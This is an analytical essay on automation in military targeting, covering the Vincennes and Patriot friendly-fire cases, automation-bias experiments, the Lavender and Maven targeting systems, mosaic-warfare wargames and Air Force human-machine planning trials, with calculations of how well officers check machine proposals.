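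The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to spot false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence.

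The US Navy F/A-18 was shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that in one of the two shootdowns the system classified a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how this happened in White's case. This battery did have a link to headquarters, where an officer ordered it to ready its launchers, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The false missile track may have come from interference between Patriot radars operating close together.

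In the third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar because the pilot thought it was part of an enemy air defence system. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the jet first.

The Defense Science Board found three broad problems: IFF performed very poorly, air defence systems didn't share a common picture, and Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic" and unsuited to the war in Iraq. Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

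With about 60 Patriot fire units, there were 60 × 41,000, or 2.46 million, possible pairings of a battery and a friendly flight. Many of those flights never came within a battery's view. But if the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile in just one of every 250,000 pairings, it would produce about ten false missile warnings, alongside the nine real missiles. Crews that trusted every warning would be wrong about half the time, even though the software rarely misidentified an aircraft.

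Hawley, who studied Patriot for the Army, also blamed uncritical trust in automation and training that taught crews routine drills at the expense of judgement. The British board called the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. Both can be true because a crew can complete its training without learning when to doubt what the screen shows.

Patriot also did its main job. The Defense Science Board judged that it had certainly stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. An assessment of Patriot's automation has to include the people those interceptions may have saved as well as the three airmen it killed.

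### More automation or less?

The Vincennes crew misread or ignored correct data, while the Patriot crews relied on incorrect output. The details of both cases complicate the apparent conclusion that the first supports more automation and the second supports less.

| Aircraft | What went wrong | How the attack began | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | The crew took a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | The captain ordered it | The altitude on the ship's own consoles |
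| Tornado | Software classified it as an anti-radiation missile | The crew fired | Narrower criteria, Mode 1 codes or a wider air picture |
| F/A-18 | The system reported a ballistic missile | The battery fired automatically once its launchers were ready | A separate order to fire, or comparison with other sensors |
| F-16 | The pilot took a friendly radar for an enemy one | The pilot fired | The positions of friendly batteries |

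Galdorisi and Tangredi argue in *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2021) that war often moves too fast for the human brain, and that in past tragedies decision-makers lacked the right information at the right time. They want AI to help people decide faster. On the Vincennes, the right information was already on the ship's displays. A simple program with no authority to fire could have helped by showing "climbing" beside the contact or flagging that a spoken report contradicted the radar.

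Handing over that authority is much harder to justify from this case. Suppose a rule had allowed Aegis to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew directly at the ship from Iran, ignored repeated warnings and came within ten miles. Flight 655 met all those conditions. Requiring the aircraft to be descending would have spared the airliner, but a fighter could attack without descending first. Exempting aircraft with civilian codes would also have spared it, but Iranian military aircraft had used those codes and sometimes followed commercial routes. Software wouldn't have panicked, but someone would still have had to choose which of these risks to accept.

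The Vincennes's systems also gave the crew some unreliable information. The separate IFF display showed a reply from the wrong place, and Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. Crowe pointed out that Aegis's makers had never promised it could identify types of aircraft. The crew therefore had to identify the aircraft themselves, using displays that made some mistakes easy.

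SpaceNews took the Defense Science Board's report to mean that Patriot had too much autonomy. That fits the F/A-18 case well, since a separate human order to fire might have saved the pilot. It fits the Tornado case less well, because people did decide to fire. Requiring a second officer in the same vehicle to approve the shot would probably have changed little, since both officers would have seen the same symbol and received no reply from the Tornado's transponder. The crew needed another source of information, which an automatic data link could have supplied.

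The critics are right about the Patriot crews, who had formal authority but little basis for using it. Supporters of advance limits are right that somebody could have written narrower criteria before the war, without the pressure of a one-minute deadline. The critics' account fits the Vincennes less well. Rogers refused to fire at 20 miles, waited about another two minutes and then made a deliberate decision to fire. He could have stopped the attack, but he was mistaken about the aircraft.

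### Coordination before the emergency

In every case except the F-16's, the deadline was short because of the supposed threat's speed, not the number of friendly units, so these cases provide little evidence about whether an officer could direct the launcher hunt.

Coordination still contributed to the mistakes. Rogers was fighting gunboats while directing other ships and monitoring a helicopter. He had delegated the air picture to the air defence officer, who also had to report both fights to headquarters by radio. The internal circuit was so busy that operators struggled to get information across. Fogarty recommended relieving the air defence officer of the radio work, a staffing change that required no new software.

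The 2003 figures also show how the task of recognising friends grows. If a force doubles both its batteries and its flights, it has four times as many pairings in which a battery could mistake a friend for an enemy. A dispersed force would face the same growth with its own drones and boats, even if software assigned every weapon perfectly.

More communication would have helped the battery that shot down the Tornado, but on the Vincennes, sharing data with other ships caused the confusion over track numbers. Both problems could affect the launcher hunt. A boat that lost its link might mistake a friendly drone for an enemy one. Boats might also get new numbers when they joined a new group, and an officer who typed in an old number could receive a different boat's position. Forces that recombine during a fight will change numbers more often than forces with fixed pairings, so their software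 has to announce every change or give each unit a permanent number.

The easiest fixes were ones a staff could have made in days or weeks, well before the emergency. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft, and the British board wanted closer cooperation between the people who planned airspace and those who used it.

### What changed afterwards

The Secretary of Defense approved most of Fogarty's recommendations in 1988. They included considering whether the large Aegis screens could show altitude, and making the IFF search area follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also proposed showing whether a contact was ascending or descending. Fogarty also wanted missile exercises to mix simulated airliners with attacking aircraft, and radio warnings to identify an aircraft by its position and transponder code. According to the Navy's later account, as reported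 in the U.S. Naval Institute case study, only one of the warnings sent before the shootdown was clear enough that Flight 655's pilot could not have thought it was for somebody else. The Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the Vincennes fired.

None of the recommendations dealt with reused track numbers, because the inquiry had ruled out that explanation. If Dotterway was right, the Navy had good reasons to improve training and displays but did not fix one likely cause of the false reports.

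Aegis still had a good safety record in 2018, but in December 2024 US Central Command announced that the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg had mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The incident shows that better displays and decades of experience had not solved the problem of recognising friendly aircraft, though one case doesn't prove that the reforms failed.

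After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command addressed the aircraft's side of the failure by recommending a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with a control authority after every take-off. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were being implemented. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, steps were also under way to install a new IFF system in all Tornados.

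For Patriot, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for a lasting fix to Mode 4. Exercises had already shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had resolved to fix it. The board expected Patriot to evolve by about 2015 into MEADS, a new system with better links to other sensors, but the United States decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS.

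Years without another Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft would be weak evidence that the reforms worked. Two shootdowns in 2.46 million possible pairings is a rate of about one in 1.2 million. At that rate, an operation with a tenth as many pairings would average 0.2 shootdowns, so it would most likely have none even without the reforms. Testing the reforms properly would require exercises where crews face many friendly aircraft, faulty transponders and a few real missiles, and examiners count the wrong shots as carefully as the successful ones.

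## Whether people who approve machine proposals really check them

According to the overload argument, officers end up approving proposals they have not really assessed. The Patriot crews of 2003 came close to that, but accidents show only the cases that went wrong. Experimenters can measure this habit by deliberately giving people false advice from a machine. People who follow it despite contrary evidence show automation bias. People can also reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Both matter to a headquarters because an officer who approves or rejects proposals regardless of their quality is not checking them.

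### A bad recommendation without a queue

In the early 2000s, the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight, and it foresaw strikes of up to 128 missiles. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to divert when a new target appeared.

Researchers trained 64 undergraduates for about an hour and a half, then gave each student two problems on paper. Each came with a table showing which missiles could reach the new target and how long the student had to redirect each one. One table also had circles that ranked the missiles, as a computer would. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking could not reflect and that made its top choice wrong.

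The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but they didn't choose correctly more often overall. Those given a wrong recommendation did worse than those given a right one, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. Students also took no longer to respond to wrong recommendations than to right ones, though noticing the conflict and puzzling over it would presumably have slowed them down.

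The extra intelligence may itself have made those problems harder, which would explain some of the errors. Still, these students had one decision to make and no backlog, so people can check poorly even when they aren't overloaded.

Cummings and Guerlain responded by planning a prototype in which software would find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead but would not recommend one. They also cite an experiment with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with unaided pilots, those given accurate advice did better and those given wrong advice did worse. The experimenters recommended displays that describe the situation rather than tell the pilot what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

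That standard may be too strict, because a biased user with a good aid can still do better than someone without one. In an experiment reported in *Automation*, people with an imperfect decision aid were right 88.67 per cent of the time, compared with 83.68 per cent for people without one. But the aid itself was right 88 per cent of the time, so its users did almost exactly as well as if they had always followed it. An armed force could reasonably adopt such an aid for its accuracy, but could not claim that users were catching many of the aid's mistakes.

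### Who follows bad advice

A 2010 review of the research by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. More recent findings are somewhat more encouraging.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right.

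People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Willingness to defer seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with more. But these figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the algorithm, not how often it misled them. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch when the images were harder, and less than two points more likely when told that the algorithm had been extensively tested.

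In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

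Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. If it were accurate, distrust would be a much bigger problem than gullibility. They counted 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets got advice from the algorithm (236 × 5 × 0.44, or 519). The total therefore seems to include rounds where the algorithm agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as having rejected the advice.

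The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more believable, although its cause is unclear because West Point both selects its students and teaches them about AI and decisions under pressure. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference in bias remained after statistical adjustment for these scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, whereas testing hardly affected how often civilians changed theirs.

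The cadets had ten aircraft to identify and no lives at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how an officer would review hundreds of proposed attacks overnight. But it does suggest that automation bias varies enough between groups that armed forces can have some influence over it.

Accountability can help too. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among people they held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Explanations are less dependable. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs make users verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model can also produce a long argument for its recommendation, which none of these experiments tested.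 An attentive officer might spot a flaw in the argument, but a tired one might read it and drop a justified doubt.

People can become less careful about checking a machine as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review that found people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program is wrong once in a thousand proposals, an officer may go weeks without finding a mistake and has little reason to expect one in the next proposal. The force may still suffer fewer mistakes in total, but it relies increasingly on the program to avoid them.

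### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The best-known allegation that people in war approved machine proposals without really checking them concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. +972 Magazine (2024) identified them only by initials. The military disputed their account in its response to the Guardian, which had seen the same testimony.

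| Question | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| What was Lavender? | An AI program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| What could officers do with its output? | Adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence | Use it as a tool, because it did not list operatives confirmed as eligible for attack |
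| What did people check? | Often only that the target was male | Whether each target met the legal definition, in an independent examination |
| How did they weigh harm to civilians? | The army systematically attacked people at home, usually at night with their families there | Commanders assessed the expected harm of each strike |

The claim of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer, who described it as their normal practice. Common Dreams quotes a source called B. as saying that a person did checks at first, but later had to verify a target "for just a few seconds". These first-hand accounts describe individual habits and can't establish the average for the whole army.

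Kahn and colleagues go further and call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they attribute how officers used Lavender to the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, senior people made the main decision, which was how certain the army had to be before it attacked.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military's statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. These could both be true if officers skipped an independent examination that the rules required. The two sides do contradict each other about the software, because the military denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the military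 does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

The officers also described a check on the program as a whole. According to +972, the army approved automatic use of the lists about two weeks into the war, after staff had manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets. The officers put the error rate at roughly 10 per cent. A sample of that size gives a fairly good estimate. If 30 of 300 names were wrong, for example, the error rate for the full list would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent.

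But an estimated error rate doesn't show which names are wrong. At ten per cent, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been listed by mistake, and confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of these errors. Only a check of each person could have prevented them, and a thorough check would have needed good information. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which would mislead even a careful reviewer who consulted nothing else.

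### Thirteen thousand strikes in Iran

In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, the main targeting program was Palantir's Maven system, with Anthropic's Claude built in. Maven draws on satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

According to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean that the program found the target, ranked it, or merely displayed it on a map, so the figure doesn't show how many targets an officer would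 have missed without AI. For comparison, The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software makes up to 12,000 detections a week, or about one every 50 seconds.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because many officers can work at once and staff may have prepared some of the targets before the war. The number of people who reviewed the targets matters more than this average. Before 2026, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

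If 20 officers had done nothing but review targets around the clock during the Iran campaign, they would have had 480 hours a day between them.

| What the officers review | Number a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target that Maven could reportedly process | 5,000 | 5.8 minutes |
| Every strike on the first day | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| Every strike on an average day of the campaign | 340 | 85 minutes |

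On these assumptions, the officers could check each strike with some care but would have to hurry to check every candidate. With five officers instead of 20, the time for each first-day strike would fall to about seven minutes. The number of strikes alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the officers really reviewed them.

There is evidence of serious mistakes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports on a strike on a school in Minab, which a Ukrainian drone developer thought had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. US senators wrote to the Secretary of War on 11 March about civilian casualties, including those at the school. In April, ARI wrote that it remained unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess and reject Maven's recommendations. Such a strike could result from old data, faulty image recognition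 or human error unrelated to AI. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the software proposed, what the officer saw, and how long the officer had to decide.

*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, although advocates often expect AI to make targeting more precise. Such harm rose after the military introduced Maven. That doesn't prove Maven caused the increase, since more frequent strikes or looser rules would also hurt more people. But it does count against treating human approval plus better software as a proven way to protect civilians.

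### What a high approval rate can hide

Suppose that a headquarters approves 98 per cent of its software's proposals. Critics might take this as proof of rubber-stamping, and the manufacturer as proof that the software works. Either could be right, because the approval rate depends on three separate quantities:

approval rate = q × (1 − f) + (1 − q) × (1 − d)

Here q is the share of proposals that are right, f is the share of right proposals that the officers refuse, and d is the share of wrong proposals that they refuse. Many combinations of the three give the same result. In this invented example, two headquarters each receive 1,000 proposals:

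| | Careful officers, good software | Idle officers, worse software |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals | 980 | 900 |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Right proposals refused | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 18 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 2 | 98 |

The idle officers refuse one proposal in fifty more or less at random, perhaps to look attentive. They approve proposals at the same rate as the careful officers, but they approve 49 times as many mistaken attacks.

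An examiner could tell the careful officers from the idle ones by mixing 50 proposals known to be wrong into the queue, such as one that labels a school as a barracks. The careful officers refuse nine wrong proposals in ten, so they would stop about 45 of the 50, while the idle officers would stop about one. Even ten planted errors would usually be enough.

An examiner who plants errors in a machine's proposals to test whether officers check them has to make the errors look real, or officers will learn to recognise the test. The software must also block the attack if an officer approves a planted error, and a fault in that block could kill people. Running the test in an exercise avoids this danger, but officers who know it is an exercise may check more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift in a war.

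Blind second reviews can use real proposals. A second officer receives the original evidence for 100 randomly chosen approvals, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first officer's decision. If second reviewers make a mistake in 3 per cent of cases, they would disagree with about three of the careful officers' approvals, nearly always because of their own mistakes, and with about 12 of the idle officers'. Unlike planted errors, which test whether officers would notice a wrong proposal, these reviews show whether wrong proposals are actually being approved.

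Neither test works if everyone relies on the same false information. If an old map shows the school as a barracks, the software, the first officer and the second officer may all agree on the attack. At least some second reviews therefore have to use another source, such as a recent photograph the software didn't have.

An easier clue to obtain is whether the approval rate changes when the software gets worse. Suppose the enemy deploys decoys and the share of wrong proposals rises to 20 per cent at both headquarters. The careful officers' approval rate would fall to about 82 per cent, while the idle officers would still approve 98 per cent. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. Such a rate is a sensible reason to start testing, but it can't by itself show that the officers have stopped checking.

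A low approval rate is also ambiguous, because it could come from careful officers with poor software or from officers who distrust good software and refuse many lawful attacks on real threats.

### Overload, policy or incentive

Officers might review machine proposals superficially because they have too many, because their orders require no more, or because they benefit from approving them. When few proposals arrive, officers will check each one more carefully if overload is the cause. If their orders are the cause, the reviews will stay brief even then, because nobody has asked for longer ones. If incentives are the cause, officers will have time to find problems but will still avoid refusing, perhaps because their superiors count strikes or demand a written reason for every refusal.

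None of the three fully explains the Tomahawk experiment. The students had no backlog, no order to accept the ranking and nothing obvious to gain from agreeing with it, although classmates were timing them with stopwatches. They seem mainly to have trusted a recommendation that looked authoritative. More staff would not fix that, but hiding the recommendation until the officer had formed a view might.

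If the officers' account is accurate, policy best explains the lack of checking in Gaza. Fortune (2024) notes that Israel had historically allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. Lavender's lists included low-ranking suspects, so a decision to widen who could be attacked produced many of the targets. Another decision let officers adopt the lists without studying the evidence.

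Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or roughly one long working day for 20 analysts. At five minutes each, the same analysts would need a little over 15 days. At an hour each, they would need about six months, but 100 analysts could finish in 37 days. A slower review would have delayed attacks and taken analysts away from other work, and some suspects would have moved in the meantime. The army could still have chosen a shorter list, a larger staff or a slower campaign.

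Overload probably helped motivate the policy. Abraham quotes a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Incentives may have contributed too. RUSI judges that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy, and The Conversation cites an officer who said the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. On the officers' account, the army saw the bottleneck and deliberately lowered the standard. The overload argument describes a different process, in which officers drift into nominal approval because proposals come too fast.

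For Iran, the evidence doesn't yet favour one explanation. O'Connor reports that former officials think the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up, which points to overload. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". That points to an incentive to approve, because an officer who refuses a target lowers the number leaders use to measure success. Maven could reportedly process far more targets than the force struck, so commanders could have refused many more without running out. Records of how many officers were on duty each night, and how often they refused, would show whether refusals stayed low throughout or fell when the queue grew.

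## What wargames, trials and new programmes show

An armed force might knowingly accept weaker checks on its software if machine coordination helped it win, and its rivals might then feel they had to do the same. The pressure to do so depends on the size of the advantage. The available estimates come from wargames, computer models and Air Force trials, funded mostly by organisations that want such software to succeed.

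### Three games against a scripted enemy

Clark and colleagues set their three games in about 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and defended the country's government against forces with great-power support. In the second, it had to confront a regional power that was attacking American allies, rescue hostages and recover nuclear material. The third and hardest game was an attack on a network of radars, air defences, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, with enemy ships and submarines offshore.

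Two American teams played each scenario separately, with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The Traditional team had the force that current Pentagon plans implied for that date and worked much as a staff does today. The Mosaic team had many small units as well as some traditional ships and aircraft. Its command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each with a third of the small units and a simplified stand-in for the control software. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting. The organisers moved the enemy according to a script they could adjust, and calculated the results with a model that always gave the same outcome for the same moves.

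In the third game, both teams decided to attack across the whole region at once. The Mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the three phases and spent the last hunting for leftover launchers. Early losses badly weakened the Traditional team's smaller force of expensive units, so it switched to one attack at a time and was still trying to reduce the enemy's long-range missiles in the final phase. The Mosaic team lost more units, but its losses cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's.

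The Mosaic planning cells also issued orders sooner, and their planning times varied less. At least three quarters of their force packages scored higher on complexity than three quarters of the Traditional team's. The higher complexity scores were almost guaranteed, because a larger number of small units can form more kill chains.

### What the games assumed

Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had already solved the hard problems of supply, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. The games included jamming, but all Mosaic units had compatible communications. The fighting lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so resupply was easy. These assumptions are reasonable for exploring a concept, but they mean that the results are estimates of how much the software would help if it worked.

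The Mosaic team also had more people. If each of its three planning cells had planned as many actions as the single Traditional team, the Mosaic team would have carried out three times as many without help from software. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but add that the Traditional team may have benefited from needing fewer people to agree.

Mosaic players mostly accepted the proposed plans "without significant question or analysis", which Clark and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the game's software and unit descriptions. Players did query some unusual plans and asked for details the software couldn't give. They also relied on a "figure of merit", a single number attached to each plan, even though it wasn't a true measure of what the force could do.

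Checking takes time, so the Mosaic cells would have lost some of their lead in speed if they had examined each plan as thoroughly as a careful staff would. Clark and colleagues report that players regarded the plans as "85 percent solutions" and spent their effort on adjusting them, but an officer in a war would also have to find out which parts were wrong.

The two teams differed in units, software and organisation, so the games can't show which difference mattered most. Clark and colleagues suspect that the Traditional team would have planned faster with a tool that predicted how its forces would fare. A third team with the small units but an ordinary human staff would have tested the overload argument more directly. If that team had coordinated its force well, the case for machine control would have been much weaker.

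The Traditional team came closest to providing such a test. In the third game, its returning players let crewed subordinate units choose their own tactics while they concentrated on the overall operation. The difference in the number of actions between the teams narrowed. But as losses mounted, the team went back to planning tactics in detail, and its fifth turn took so long that it had no time to plan the sixth.

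Sceptics of automation can cite the improvement, and advocates can cite the collapse. Both may have happened because commanders delegate more readily when they can tolerate a subordinate's mistake. Each ship the Traditional team lost made its remaining ships more valuable. Commanders of cheap boats might keep delegating for longer, even without software.

War on the Rocks describes another mosaic wargame, in which human experts with planning aids played the machine controller. It concluded that a force could build a mosaic partly from existing equipment but would need better command and control to manage the kill webs. The game could explore how such a force might fight, but it was a poor test of the software's speed because people did some of the machine's work.

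### Two models of a divided force

*Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021), from the US research organisation RAND, uses simpler models to study the value of small units. It compares platforms that carry every capability with platforms that each carry only some. Dividing the capabilities raised the tempo against simple targets, which required few capabilities. Against more complex targets, it helped when the separate platforms worked together effectively. In the launcher hunt, one drone can photograph a road alone, but a strike needs a drone, a relay and a boat at the right time.

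RAND calls this orchestration a critical need for future investment. The result supports the claim that a dispersed force is worth much less without good coordination, but it has no bearing on whether a person should approve the strike. DARPA sponsored both this study and the wargames.

The second model is a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. Suppose each side has six units of strength to divide among three battlefields, but the traditional side has to send its strength in blocks of three. The mosaic side sends four units to one battlefield and one to each of the others. If the traditional side sends its blocks to different battlefields, it loses two battlefields in two of the three possible arrangements. If it sends both blocks to the same battlefield, it always loses the other two.

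*Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) reports that this kind of advantage fades as the forces grow, because a side with twenty blocks can divide its strength almost as finely as it likes. But the advantage persists at any size if the forces have several capabilities and the battlefields respond to them differently. It also persists despite random breakdowns.

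In a Blotto game, the players divide their forces before the fight and never have to coordinate them under pressure. A human staff with a few hours to plan could therefore gain much of this advantage. The model supports buying small units more strongly than it supports letting software direct them.

### Software against Air Force planners

The US Air Force has compared software with people directly in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, which lasted two weeks, American and Canadian personnel worked with software developers, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) for the first two experiments and from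 Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, for the third.

| Experiment | People | Software | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline time not given | Seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, August 2025 | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds | Some of the software's plans would not have worked |
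| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 48 per cent valid for people, 97 per cent for the best tool |

DASH 2 tested the choice of the best available weapon for an already identified target. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of its plans were viable. Both statements can be true, since the people's plans may have had just as many faults. Claude described the software's errors as subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. He wanted a person to keep checking for them, but a hurried officer is most likely to miss errors of this kind.

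Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 for each problem. Checking one company's output at five minutes per solution would take more than 500 hours, so an officer would look at only the first few. Software that writes plans faster can therefore reduce the planners' workload while adding to that of the person who approves the plans.

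The 97 per cent from DASH 3 is impressive, but it is the score of the best tool, while the 48 per cent describes people in general. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would be fairer. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, added several caveats:

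- The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities.
- People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing. People forgot parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.
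- The participants used unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.
- Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Officers in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems with too much to read, and software that retains every page would help them. The data preparation is a more serious concern, because companies wouldn't have time to tidy the spreadsheets during a war. But the companies in DASH 2 had only two weeks to build their tools, so the 2025 results probably understate what software can do now.

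A rough calculation suggests how much of the advantage would survive a proper human check. Suppose that people need 19 minutes to write a plan and software needs one, and that an officer then spends five minutes on a check that catches every bad plan. The average time for each valid plan would be

people: (19 + 5) ÷ 0.48 = 50 minutes

software: (1 + 5) ÷ 0.97 = 6.2 minutes

Without the check, the software could deliver a plan every minute, but about three in every hundred would be faulty. The software saves 44 minutes with the check in place, and removing the check would save only about five more. Those five minutes could still matter if the enemy's software also needs six minutes to produce a plan.

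The Air Force mostly evaluated its own project. The team developing its new battle management system led the experiments, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected the data on operators in DASH 2. An outside evaluation would be more convincing, although Ohlund's openness about the caveats counts in the project's favour.

Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported that another experiment in the series, in May 2026, had again produced faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In a later DASH event, a Space Force officer led a crew of Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, quotes its leader as saying that a well-designed combination of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. This does not show whether operators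 use that attention to check plans.

### A hundredfold cut in staff

The most striking staffing claim is that 20 people using Maven matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. This comparison exaggerates Maven's contribution, because computers, communications and weapons also improved over the next two decades. A present-day staff doing the same job without Maven would be a better baseline. If the figure of 20 counts only people inside the cell, it also omits any work that moved to engineers and data specialists elsewhere.

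Even if Maven accounts for only part of the cut, the remaining staff have far less time for each target. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people on duty around the clock would have 48 hours of staff time for each one, while 20 people would have 29 minutes. Much of the lost time went on clerical work that nobody would miss, but a large staff has more people who might notice a mistake. A commander could keep 100 people instead of 20, still a twentieth of the 2003 staff, and assign the extra 80 to checking.

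### Buying first

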